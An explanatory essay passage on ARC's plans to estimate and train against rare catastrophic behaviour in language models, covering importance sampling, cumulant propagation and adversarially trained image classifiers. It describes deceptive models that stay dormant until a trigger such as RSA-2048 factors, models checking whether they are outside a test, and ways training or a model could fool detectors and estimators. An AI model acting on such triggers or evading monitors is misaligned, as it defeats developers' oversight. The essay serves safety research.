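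Their measure of error was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, or exp(−e) + e − 1 in terms of the estimation error e. It is zero when the estimate is right. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure penalises underestimates, the dangerous mistake, more heavily. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
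|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the target's score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both forms of importance sampling did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition at every model size. It came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish text on the one-layer model. None of the methods was very precise. The best loss on the four-layer model was 1.48, which is what an estimate scores if it is about four times too low or 11 times too high.

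These losses also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many raw estimates were zero, which would have given an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer estimating the risk of a catastrophe too rare to sample has no known probabilities to fit a curve to.

The recombining method's lead over a constant guess shrank from 0.80 on the one-layer model to 0.46 on the four-layer one. With far more samples than its normal budget, the method improved and then levelled off at a loss still worse than importance sampling's. Wu and Hilton concluded that the independence assumption was the problem. The remaining error is therefore repeatable, and training can exploit it.

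ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that importance sampling's advantage might have been even larger with more advanced methods than the two Wu and Hilton tried. ARC is nonetheless more interested in activation extrapolation, because it could work where every search for a bad input fails. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of that hash, about 1 in 10^77.

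### What training on these estimates would do

Wu and Hilton explain what training a model against their estimates would amount to, but they did not train any model this way, so their results don't show whether it would lower the true risk.

If the probability is estimated by importance sampling, training to lower it would amount to adversarial training. Importance sampling searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, and the estimate is a weighted count of those it finds. Training lowers the estimate by making the model behave well on those inputs. Failures that the search can't find add nothing to the estimate, so lowering it doesn't require removing them. A developer who repeats the process until the estimate is zero may have removed every failure, or only those that this search can find. Wu and Hilton note that models trained against one kind of search usually gain little protection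 against others.

Activation extrapolation could lower the probability of failures that no search has found. Training could move the activations away from any pairs of a and b that would produce the target, even if no real input had ever combined those values. Wu and Hilton see this as the main reason to develop such methods further.

The developer would first need a smooth version of the estimate. Quadratic Logit Decomposition returns the fraction of pairs that produce the target, and a very small change in the weights usually leaves this fraction unchanged.

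A smoother version would still have the independence problem. The method collects the values of a and the values of b separately, so its estimate doesn't depend on how they were paired. Suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is unusually large on one input in 30,000. The estimate is about 1 in a billion. If a and b are always large on the same inputs, the true probability is 1 in 30,000, and more samples won't correct the estimate.

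### Three conditions that coincide

ARC uses a similar product to explain why using structure can be more efficient than sampling. In its example, a detector returns 1 only if the model's output meets three conditions. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling would take roughly 10^18 inputs, but ARC says about 3 million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, which can then be multiplied.

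The following continuation is invented, not ARC's. Suppose training makes each condition slightly rarer but also makes all three hold on the same inputs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each condition | 10 in 10 million | 9 in 10 million |
| Relation between the conditions | Independent | Always occur together |
| Risk estimate q | 10^−18 | 7.3 × 10^−19 |
| True risk p | 10^−18 | 9 × 10^−7 |
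| Expected catastrophes in a billion uses | One billionth | 900 |

The estimate q falls by 27% while the true risk p rises by a factor of 900 billion. ln p rises by 27.5 and the log error e falls by 27.8, so ln q falls by 0.3.

Training on q would explain why each condition became rarer, but not why the three came to occur together. The estimate depends only on their separate probabilities, so training on it neither rewards nor penalises a change in how they are related. That change would need another cause. Ordinary training for usefulness might favour it if one shared feature could replace three separate ones and leave more of the network free for other tasks.

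The pressure would be stronger if outputs that met all three conditions earned a high reward on the model's ordinary task. For example, an engineering assistant might score well with plans that happen to be catastrophic. Training would then favour producing such plans as often as possible without raising q, which the model could do by making the three conditions occur together. A model with its own goals and knowledge of the estimator could have the same incentive.

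The true risk can exceed the product by only a limited amount. The conditions can't all hold together more often than the rarest one holds alone, and the probability of the rarest is at most the kth root of the product of k probabilities. With three conditions and an estimate of 10^−18, the true risk is therefore at most 10^−6. To guarantee a true risk below 1 in a billion this way, the developer would need an estimate below 10^−27 with three conditions and below 10^−180 with 20.

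The developer could instead use the smallest of the three probabilities as the estimate. If the probabilities are right, this is an upper bound on the true risk. In the example, it equals the true risk after training but is a trillion times too high before training. It would also give a harmless model and a dangerous one similar estimates if they differed only in whether the conditions coincide.

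A better estimator would include the correlation by multiplying the probability of the first condition by the probability of the second given the first, and then by the probability of the third given both. After training these are 9 × 10^−7, 1 and 1, so the estimate would be right. If the estimator had included the correlation throughout training, training on q would also have discouraged the change, because the estimate would have risen as the conditions became correlated. An estimator that included only the correlation between the first two conditions would give 8.1 × 10^−13, still about a million times too low.

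In this example, sampling could also catch the error. If the developer checked all three conditions on each of three million fresh inputs, they would have a 93% chance of finding at least one catastrophe. If each condition held only once in a trillion inputs, the same test would almost certainly find nothing.

ARC knows that missed correlations are a problem. It gives the example of a small circuit that outputs 1 if switches 1 and 2 are both on and switches 2 and 3 are both on. With random switches the true probability is 1/8, but a method that tracks only averages returns 1/16, because it treats switch 2 as two independent switches.

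The Alignment Research Center's tail-risk post gives an example with a larger error. The first layer of a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes both the answer and the input to the second layer. The second layer calculates the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. An estimator that models one layer at a time and can't predict the function's answers treats them as independent coin flips and returns 0.5. ARC concludes that an estimator has to model all the layers together.

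One reader of the post argued that networks will often contain correlations like these, because they combine several pieces of evidence about the same fact. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when ten checks all indicate that it is no longer in a test, and each check passes on one input in 1,000. An estimator that treats the checks as independent would put the probability of catastrophe at 10^−30. But if the same event makes all ten pass, the true probability is 1 in 1,000. The error grows exponentially with the number of checks, so a model that used more of them would get a much lower estimate without being any safer.

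Someone replying from ARC's side agreed with the argument and conceded that the plan was unlikely to work entirely as hoped. ARC hopes to follow the training process and update the estimator with any correlations that training creates.

### Objections to the plan

A former ARC researcher who had worked on this agenda set out several objections in 2025. The most basic is that good estimates may be impossible to obtain. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. The text could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and it isn't clear how anyone could add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what is on the internet.

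ARC's usual response is that the estimator needs only as much information about the risk as the model has, or as the training process that produced it had. The former researcher could not work out exactly what this means, even after a year at ARC. In the clearest case, a scheming model has its own estimate of how likely it is to get an opportunity to act. But learning that estimate means extracting a belief that the model may hide. This is a separate, long-standing problem, and the researcher saw no reason why calculating probabilities over many inputs would solve it.

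Correlations that exist in the world rather than in the model are another difficulty. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three appear together in 8 prompts in a trillion, but untrue prompts may well be unkind more often than others. Looking inside the model may not reveal how often. This matters less for training than for a safety report, since a developer who constructs D can know how its properties are related. But D is hard to construct. Its inputs have to be realistic enough that a deceptive model might act on them, and the search has to move towards dangerous distributions without any dangerous inputs to guide it.

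The objection that matters most for Goodhart's law is that the estimate has to be very reliable on the distributions the search constructs. Otherwise, training could lower the estimate while the danger remains. An error would still be harmless if it were the same for every distribution and every model.

Errors that differ between distributions are more serious, and the search for D does not correct them. Suppose the true risk is 1 in a billion on one distribution and 1 in 10,000 on another. If the estimator is right about the first but returns 1 in a trillion for the second, the search will choose the first. Training will then reduce the smaller risk and may leave the larger one unchanged. The search could therefore end with no high estimates while the risk on the second distribution is still 1 in 10,000.

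Another reader of the tail-risk post asked how ARC's methods differ from certified defences for image classifiers, which prove a limit on how much a small change to an image can affect the output. Someone on ARC's side replied that ARC looks for a best guess instead, because provable limits tend to become uselessly loose after a few layers. The reply acknowledged that with a best guess it is hard to know whether the estimates are reasonable, especially once a developer trains against them.

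The former researcher did not entirely reject using the estimate as a training signal. For this purpose, the estimate has to fall when the model becomes safer, but it doesn't have to be a probability usable in a safety report. The researcher thought experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be useful, since they might lead to a form of adversarial training that works on triggers too rare to find.

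### A trigger that no distribution covers

Some triggers may be impossible for any such search to find. For example, RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit product of two large primes, which are far too hard for ordinary computers to find. A deceptive model could behave well until it reads the correct factors, and then misbehave. It can check the factors by multiplying them, so false ones would not fool it. By the time somebody factorises the number, the model may be in wide use.

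Although an ordinary red team can't write the triggering input, the developer can define a distribution that includes it, such as inputs containing a random 1,024-bit number. Each factor has 1,024 bits, so the chance that the random number is a factor is about 1 in 10^308. The trigger would add only this much to even a perfect estimate of the risk, and the former researcher argued that this would be too small to distinguish from the noise in training.

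Training on ln q instead of q doesn't solve this. The logarithm makes small risks count for more, because the gradient of ln q is the gradient of q divided by q. But each kind of failure still affects the gradient in proportion to its share of q. If all other failures together have a probability of 10^−30, the trigger contributes one part in 10^278. Training would have to remove almost every other failure before it had any noticeable effect on this one.

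ARC accepts that the scheme needs to handle this case. It suggests that D should be flexible enough to include distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "inputs that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048". Anyone can describe this distribution, and the model's risk on it would be close to 1. The estimator would have to deduce that risk from the model's structure, without an example of the input. The search would also have to find that description among all the other tests that a model might use. The former researcher knew of no proposed solution.

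### Whether the detector must be robust too

Even a perfect estimator only calculates how often C fires. A reader of the tail-risk post asked whether this limits the plan. If a developer can't train M directly against a monitor because M learns to fool it, training M against the estimated probability of triggering that monitor should fail for the same reason.

ARC's side agreed in reply that C would have to be reasonably robust, but suggested that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough. If a deceptive model attempts a catastrophe on one input in a million, its probability of triggering C is then one in a trillion, which an accurate estimator could still distinguish from zero.

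This argument depends on the words "any particular". If C catches every kind of catastrophe with probability at least f, the rate of attempts is at most p/f. With f at one in a million, lowering p to 10^−18 limits the rate to at most one attempt per trillion inputs. An average detection rate of one in a million isn't enough, because training could lower p to zero by moving the model to plans that C never catches.

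A weaker detector also leaves less room for false alarms. The Alignment Research Center notes that some harmless actions might trigger C, much as specially altered images fool image classifiers. If benign models produce such actions more often than C catches deceptive models, the estimate can't distinguish the two kinds of model. With a detection rate of 1 in a million, the false-alarm rate in the example above would have to be well below 1 in a trillion. Wu and Hilton suggest defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident.

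Making C more thorough can make the risk harder to estimate, because the estimator has to analyse M and C together, and a detector that reasons in writing for a long time may involve far more computation than M. The reader doubted that ARC's methods could follow such reasoning, partly because choosing each word is an abrupt step rather than a smooth one. According to the reply, there was a gap but it was probably manageable, since estimating risk through even one pass of a network already requires solving most of the hard problems. There is little evidence on this yet. Wu and Hilton's recombining method did worse on deeper models, but the deepest had only four layers.

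ARC's longer-term plan for an imperfect C is to add a second detector, A, that returns 1 when C fails to fire for an unusual reason. The developer would first make C robust enough that M could fool it only by deliberately working out how. The developer would then use the structure of the networks to build an explanation of why C normally doesn't fire on the training inputs. On an ordinary input, C might not fire because the proposed action is harmless. If C doesn't fire because M has designed the action to look harmless, the usual explanation doesn't apply and A should return 1.

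The search for D would then raise the probability that either detector fires, and training would lower it. Fooling C would no longer reduce this probability, so M would have to avoid catastrophes for the usual reason. However, A adds its own source of error, because training could also lower the probability by finding actions that fool C in a way the explanation wrongly counts as normal.

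## Estimating risk from the weights while training changes them

ARC plans to watch training, record the structure it adds to the network, and pass that record to the estimator so that it doesn't miss correlations that training creates. ARC has a general conjecture about how good such an estimator could be. It also has a working algorithm for an easier case, wide networks whose weights are still random.

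### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator given a short explanation of a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling, with about the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator has to deduce its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that the network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a network outputs 0 on average, but running it on 100 inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 inputs it has checked and keeps the old prediction for the rest. With 20-bit inputs, there are 1,048,576 possibilities, so the estimate is about 0.0001. If the network really does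 always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator should return 1 only once it has that explanation. This caution makes sense for a deceptive network, whose behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour on other inputs, though it seems unreasonable for an ordinary one.

To put the principle in symbols, let θ be the weights and M_θ(c, x) the output of the model and the catastrophe detector together. The input has two parts: a context c, which specifies the question, and a random part x. Write m(c) for the average of M_θ(c, x) over x, and v(c) for its variance. The estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and a tolerance ε, and returns a guess at m(c). The conjecture is that every architecture has a mechanistic G, and every θ has an explanation π of at most roughly its own size, such that for every ε:

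- G takes at most a constant times 1/ε² as long as one run of the network.
- The average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − m(c))² is at most ε² times the average over c of v(c).

The two limits are the running time and expected squared error of sampling, which averages 1/ε² random runs. The context rules out a trivial solution, since π could simply contain the answer if there were only one question.

ARC gives an example of why this might be possible. A circuit of logic gates has 100 on/off inputs. A simple calculation predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but about 10,000 random runs would show that it does so 49% of the time. One possible cause is that several gates share inputs and are therefore correlated, and π can include this fact. Another is that only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, π only needs to list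 the ten inputs, and the estimator can use its time to run all 1,024 cases.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes. If the output is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is about p, so the principle allows an error of about ε√p. With 10,000 runs and a true risk of 1 in a trillion, the allowed error is 1 in 100 million, which is 10,000 times the risk, so an estimator that returned zero would pass. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, such as trained networks. The safety plan depends on both this hope and the principle.

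### Building the explanation during training

The principle is only that an explanation exists, so a developer still has to find it. ARC's "train and explain" version therefore adds a training algorithm T and an explaining algorithm E. T turns a random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the choice of training data, into finished weights T(s). E receives the same seed and produces the explanation E(s) in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an E that makes the estimator as accurate as sampling, on average over seeds and contexts. In practice, E would run alongside training and update the explanation as the weights change. ARC would accept an explanation that took as much compute to produce as training the model.

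Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by an ARC researcher, explains why it may be impossible to wait until training is over and analyse the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. Someone who had watched the network form might still understand it, just as anyone who had watched the makers of RSA-2048 multiply the two primes would know its factors. This argument doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles weights.

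ARC calls the information the estimator receives "advice". Whenever the model learns a fact, the advice is supposed to gain it too. Winer gives the example of a model that knows, though no human does, that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If the model's plan relied on that fact, the estimator would also have it and could recognise the danger. The monitoring would have to start early, and a former ARC researcher warned that ARC's approach could fail if companies only adapted models they had already trained.

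The estimator can't check the advice it gets from E. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E observed the search and can report that the network is an outlier, but it has no short proof, so the estimator has to use the report without verifying it. ARC considers this acceptable because the train-and-explain guarantee already covers the accuracy of estimates that use E's advice. A version with checkable advice would allow the estimator more time by a factor of the number of weights, which is in the billions for a large model. Checking would also help with finding explanations. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argued that with a formal definition of an explanation and a way to verify one, finding explanations becomes a search with an easily computed objective, so an explainer whose output can't be verified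 needs some other objective.

The conjecture also does not guarantee an accurate estimate when the estimate itself steers training. It states that each training algorithm has an explainer that works for it. Suppose E₁ works for ordinary training, and the developer then trains the model to lower the estimate that uses E₁'s advice. This is a new training algorithm, and E₁'s advice may be bad for the models it produces. According to the conjecture, some explainer E₂ works for the new algorithm, but training against an estimate that uses E₂'s advice would be a third algorithm. The developer needs a single explainer that stays accurate under the training it helps to steer, and the published statement of the conjecture does not say that one exists.

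### Carrying a distribution through a network

ARC's most developed result needs no advice, because the weights are random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In these simple networks, each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to each sum. The function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the task is to estimate the average output of one particular network. (Wilson Wu, one of the lead authors, is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.)

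Cumulant propagation describes the distribution of each layer's values with a list of numbers called cumulants. It calculates each layer's list from the previous layer's, without running any inputs through the network. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the layer's values depart from normal. In a wide random network, each neuron's input is a sum of many small contributions, so it is nearly normal and a short list of cumulants describes it well.

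The cumulants of the weighted sums follow exactly from those of the previous layer, but ReLU is harder to handle. For example, if a unit has two inputs with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, its sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. After ReLU, the mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The mean square is 0.5, because ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, and the mean square was 1 before. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. So far, every number is exact apart from rounding.

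A second unit, with weights of 1 and 0, has the same mean and variance as the first. The covariance of the two sums is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. To estimate the covariance after ReLU, the second-order version of the algorithm multiplies this by the average slope of ReLU for each unit. The slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so the average is one half for both units. The estimated covariance is therefore 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15, while the true value is 0.18.

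Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts the second value from the first. The difference has a mean of 0 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.38, and the algorithm treats it as normally distributed too.

| | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean after ReLU | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Probability that the sum exceeds 3 | 0.6 in a million | 25 in a million |

The estimated mean is about 40% too high, and the estimated probability is about 40 times too low. With only two units in the layer, the sum is far from normally distributed and is exactly zero 35% of the time. The error is worst in the tail, the part of the distribution that matters for a rare catastrophe. The third-order cumulant is zero here by symmetry, so a correction would have to start with the fourth.

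The slope shortcut is more accurate in wider networks because the typical covariance between two units is around 1/√n at width n. At width 256 this is 0.06, and the shortcut underestimates the covariance by only about 2%. The shortcut is inaccurate at any width for a unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself. For the first unit above, it would give 0.25 instead of the true 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

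### The theorem and the measurements

With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows. At width 256, a full table of covariances has about 65,000 entries, and a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form for orders three and above that cuts the running time by a factor of about n.

For a network of width n, the compressed version provably reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², whereas sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². For example, at width 256 with ε² = 1/256², sampling takes 65,536 runs of the network, while the compressed version takes about as much computation as 256 runs, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes a fixed depth, a small enough ε, independent normal weights, and polynomial activations in place of ReLU. The error is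 averaged over the random choice of weights.

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks, running each on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. The method's error appears to grow as the Kth power of depth, while sampling error doesn't grow with depth. The method also did badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse. Measured by running time, ARC's unoptimised code still beat sampling with two hidden layers but often lost to it on deeper networks.

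For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. The networks had four hidden layers and a width of 256, and the third-order algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Once the true probability falls below 1 in 5,695, sampling is worse than guessing zero. The algorithm's relative error was sometimes under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000. It beat the other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. For even rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

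The error measure penalises underestimates lightly. It divides the root-mean-square error by the root-mean-square probability for a group of networks with similar probabilities. An estimate of zero therefore counts as a 100% error, and an estimate a million times too low counts as almost exactly the same. An estimate three times too high counts as 200%. The algorithm could score 30% even if it returned zero for one network in 11 and was exactly right about the rest. That would be an excellent average, but training that selected for low estimates would favour the network with the estimate of zero.

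### Training a student on the estimate

Cumulant propagation gives estimates that vary smoothly with the weights, so a developer can train on them. Wu and colleagues tried this in an experiment they call mechanistic distillation, in which they trained one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. They estimated the student's error rather than any risk, but the experiment tests gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate, which ARC's plan requires.

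The teacher and student networks each had 16 inputs, 16 outputs and four hidden layers, with 16 units per hidden layer in the teacher and eight in the student. The teacher's weights were random. The loss was the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over the outputs and over normally distributed inputs.

To estimate this loss, Wu and colleagues treated the two networks as a single network with 24 units in each hidden layer and no connections between the teacher's part and the student's. They gave both parts the same input distribution, with each input to the teacher perfectly correlated with the matching input to the student, and carried the means and covariances through to the outputs. For a teacher output A and a student output B, the loss is then

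(mean of A − mean of B)² + variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

Wu and colleagues trained a second student in the ordinary way, estimating the loss at each step from 36 random inputs so that both methods used about the same computation per step. Both students trained for 256 steps. They tuned the learning rate for each method to within a factor of two, choosing 0.25 for ordinary training and 0.5 for mechanistic training. Mechanistic training worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Both students' final losses were below the outputs' average variance of 0.23, so both had learned something about the teacher.

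Whether Goodhart's law was at work depends on how the student's estimated loss compared with its true loss as training went on. Wu and colleagues compared the estimate with a sampled loss, but they say only in general terms that the estimate was biased with no variance and that the reverse was true of the sampled loss. They give no figure for the bias and don't say whether it grew during training. They suggest that the bias may explain why ordinary training did better, because independent errors can cancel out over many steps and a bias can't. They also suggest a second possible reason, which is that their algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it trains.

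The earlier arithmetic shows one way a bias can grow during training. Suppose a first-layer unit in the student learns to copy one in the teacher exactly, and each unit's sum has a variance of 1. The true squared difference between their values is zero. The algorithm treats them as two different units, so it uses the slope shortcut to estimate their covariance as 0.25. The estimated squared difference is then 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.18. The estimate would be right if the units were unrelated, but it gets worse as they become more alike, which is what the training is meant to achieve. In this case the error only makes a good student look worse than it is. If a catastrophe required both units to have high values at once, underestimating the same covariance could make the estimated risk too low.

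A more direct test seems feasible with the same tools. A researcher could train a network of width 256 to lower the estimated probability that an output exceeds 3, and then run the network on 17 billion inputs. An event with a true probability of 1 in a million would occur about 17,000 times, enough to show whether the true probability had fallen along with the estimate.

### From random networks to trained ones

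The theorem's guarantee, like the one for ARC's random lists of switches, holds only on average, and training can select networks with much larger errors. For example, a root-mean-square error of 1 in a million allows an error of 1 in 1,000 on one network in a million, because 10^−6 × (10^−3)² = 10^−12.

ARC accepts that trained networks need new methods. Its post introducing the paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

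The main obstacle is that the method drops high-order cumulants, which are small in wide random networks but may not be in trained ones. For example, suppose units A and B are each on half the time, independently, and training makes a third unit C switch on exactly when A and B agree. Any two of the three are independent, so the covariances are all zero, and an estimator that tracks only means and covariances puts the probability that all three are on at 1/8, when it is actually 1/4. A third-order cumulant would reveal the connection, but similar connections can involve any number of units. At width 256, a full table of tenth-order cumulants would have about 10^24 entries, so the advice would have to specify which few to track.

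ARC has started with a network that has one very wide hidden layer and trained weights only in its second layer. Even for this network, ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work. The advice would instead contain the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, which ARC believes it can learn during training. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. As of 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on this problem but had not solved it.

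A more general idea is to treat a trained network as a random draw from some structured distribution of weights. If the advice supplied that distribution, methods that work on average could apply again. ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as first stated. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of finding structure and giving it to an estimator, and that continued failure to find good simple examples would be a serious warning sign. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimation algorithms, but again for random MLPs.

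### Inputs chosen in advance

In ARC's scheme, the input distribution D changes along with the weights. In August 2026 an online critic objected that all of ARC's published results fix the distribution before the estimator runs. The MLP results use normal inputs, and the matching sampling principle uses uniformly random bits. The critic compared the danger to a trojan, a hidden harmful function in software. If the sensors in real use report four significant figures and the test equipment reports three, a trojan can stay inactive until it receives a fourth, and even an exact estimate of the risk on the test distribution would not reveal it.

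ARC had already partly answered this objection. A generative network can turn random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals. If the generator counts as the first part of M_θ, the input to the whole system is uniformly random again. The critic thought that this only moved the problem, which seems right. Once the generator is part of the network, searching for a more dangerous D means training the generator. The estimator then has to be accurate for a network whose two parts are both trained, and the theorem for random weights doesn't apply to either part. A generator that never produces a four-figure reading would still miss the trojan.

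ARC asks the estimator to be accurate only on average over contexts, because a context could describe an arbitrary program about which π contains no information. A similar difficulty arises here because a search for the most dangerous situation doesn't pick contexts at random, so the estimator may be inaccurate for the ones it selects.

Real inputs also have statistics that nobody can deduce, such as how often people ask for homework help. Winer would let the estimator learn these from samples, on the grounds that nature, unlike the model's weights, hasn't been optimized to look good to the developer. He makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. In a simple case, where the inputs are normally distributed with a known variance and an unknown mean, the estimator can learn the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. ARC has spent little time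 on harder cases.

Winer's June 2026 overview describes the goal as an "adversarially robust estimator". He believes that such robustness requires monitoring the training process. The 2026 algorithm doesn't test that belief, because a random network has no training history to monitor.

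## Image classifiers trained against a cheap attack and against a proved bound

For more than a decade, researchers have trained image classifiers against estimates of the classifiers' worst behaviour, and here they can check the results independently.

The true quantity is the classifier's worst loss on an image, rather than a probability. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and the worst loss is the highest that an attacker can cause by changing each pixel by at most ε. This limit is usually 8 brightness levels out of 255, a change that is hard for a person to notice.

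Nobody can find the worst loss by trying every change. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 3,072 pixel values. Even if each value could only go up or down by exactly ε, there would be about 10^925 altered images to try. Developers therefore estimate the worst loss, often by running an attack, which searches for a harmful change. The loss it finds can't exceed the worst loss, so the error is zero or negative. They can instead calculate an upper bound that provably holds for every allowed change, which makes the error zero or positive.

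### An attack with a single step

The cheapest common attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates whether raising each pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises it:

altered image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

If the loss changes at a constant rate across the allowed range, this is the worst possible change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) doesn't rely on that assumption. It takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has moved further than ε. Testers often repeat it from several random starting points.

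PGD can also miss the worst change, but in one comparison its estimate was close to the exact answer. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks that were small enough to verify exactly to recognise handwritten digits. One network's accuracy under attack was 97.53% when measured with PGD and 96.8% when verified exactly.

Adversarial training runs a new attack on the classifier at every training step. This makes training take about twice as long with FGSM and about ten times as long with a ten-step attack. People use FGSM because it is faster, but training against it can lower the FGSM loss without lowering the worst-case loss.

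Suppose a single pixel may change by up to 8 levels. The loss is 0.5 at the pixel's original value and rises by 0.05 per level, so it is 0.9 at +8 and 0.1 at −8. FGSM finds an upward slope, moves the pixel to +8 and correctly returns 0.9. Training could lower this estimate by reducing the loss at +8. It could also add a ripple to the loss, less than one level wide, that reverses the slope at the original value. FGSM would then move the pixel to −8 and return 0.1, although the loss at +8 would still be 0.9. A PGD attack that started at +3 and moved two levels at a time would climb to +8 and return 0.9.

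The FGSM estimate in this example is lower than the loss on the unaltered image. The worst-case loss cannot be lower, because the attacker has the option of leaving the image unaltered. If a classifier does better on attacked images than on ordinary ones, that is therefore a sign that the attack has stopped working.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found this sign in a large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After training on FGSM images, the network correctly labelled 76.6% of unaltered images and 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8 levels. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its step, and they believed the network had learned to recognise the resulting pattern and infer the label from it.

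They avoided the leak by switching to a single-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely, which doesn't require the correct label. Adversarial training raised accuracy against this attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. Almost none of the improvement carried over to a stronger version that takes many small steps, against which accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% without adversarial training.

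Removing the label from the attack may not always prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) observed leaking even when the attack didn't use the correct label, and suggested that it occurs because the attack's step can lower the loss. The ripple in the one-pixel example has this effect.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general explanation. A flexible enough network can reach a very low FGSM loss either by becoming robust, so that no small change to an image raises the loss much, or by bending the loss surface near each image, so that a single gradient step no longer finds the harmful changes. They called the second outcome a degenerate minimum and compared it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

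They tested this on the network from the 2016 experiments. The table gives the percentage of images that that network and an ordinary one of the same design each mislabelled.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

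The trained network is almost as accurate under the single-step attack as it is without an attack. Its error rate more than doubles if the attacker takes a random step first. This random step helps the attacker more than an extra gradient step does, so the gradient at the original image has become less useful to the attacker than a random direction.

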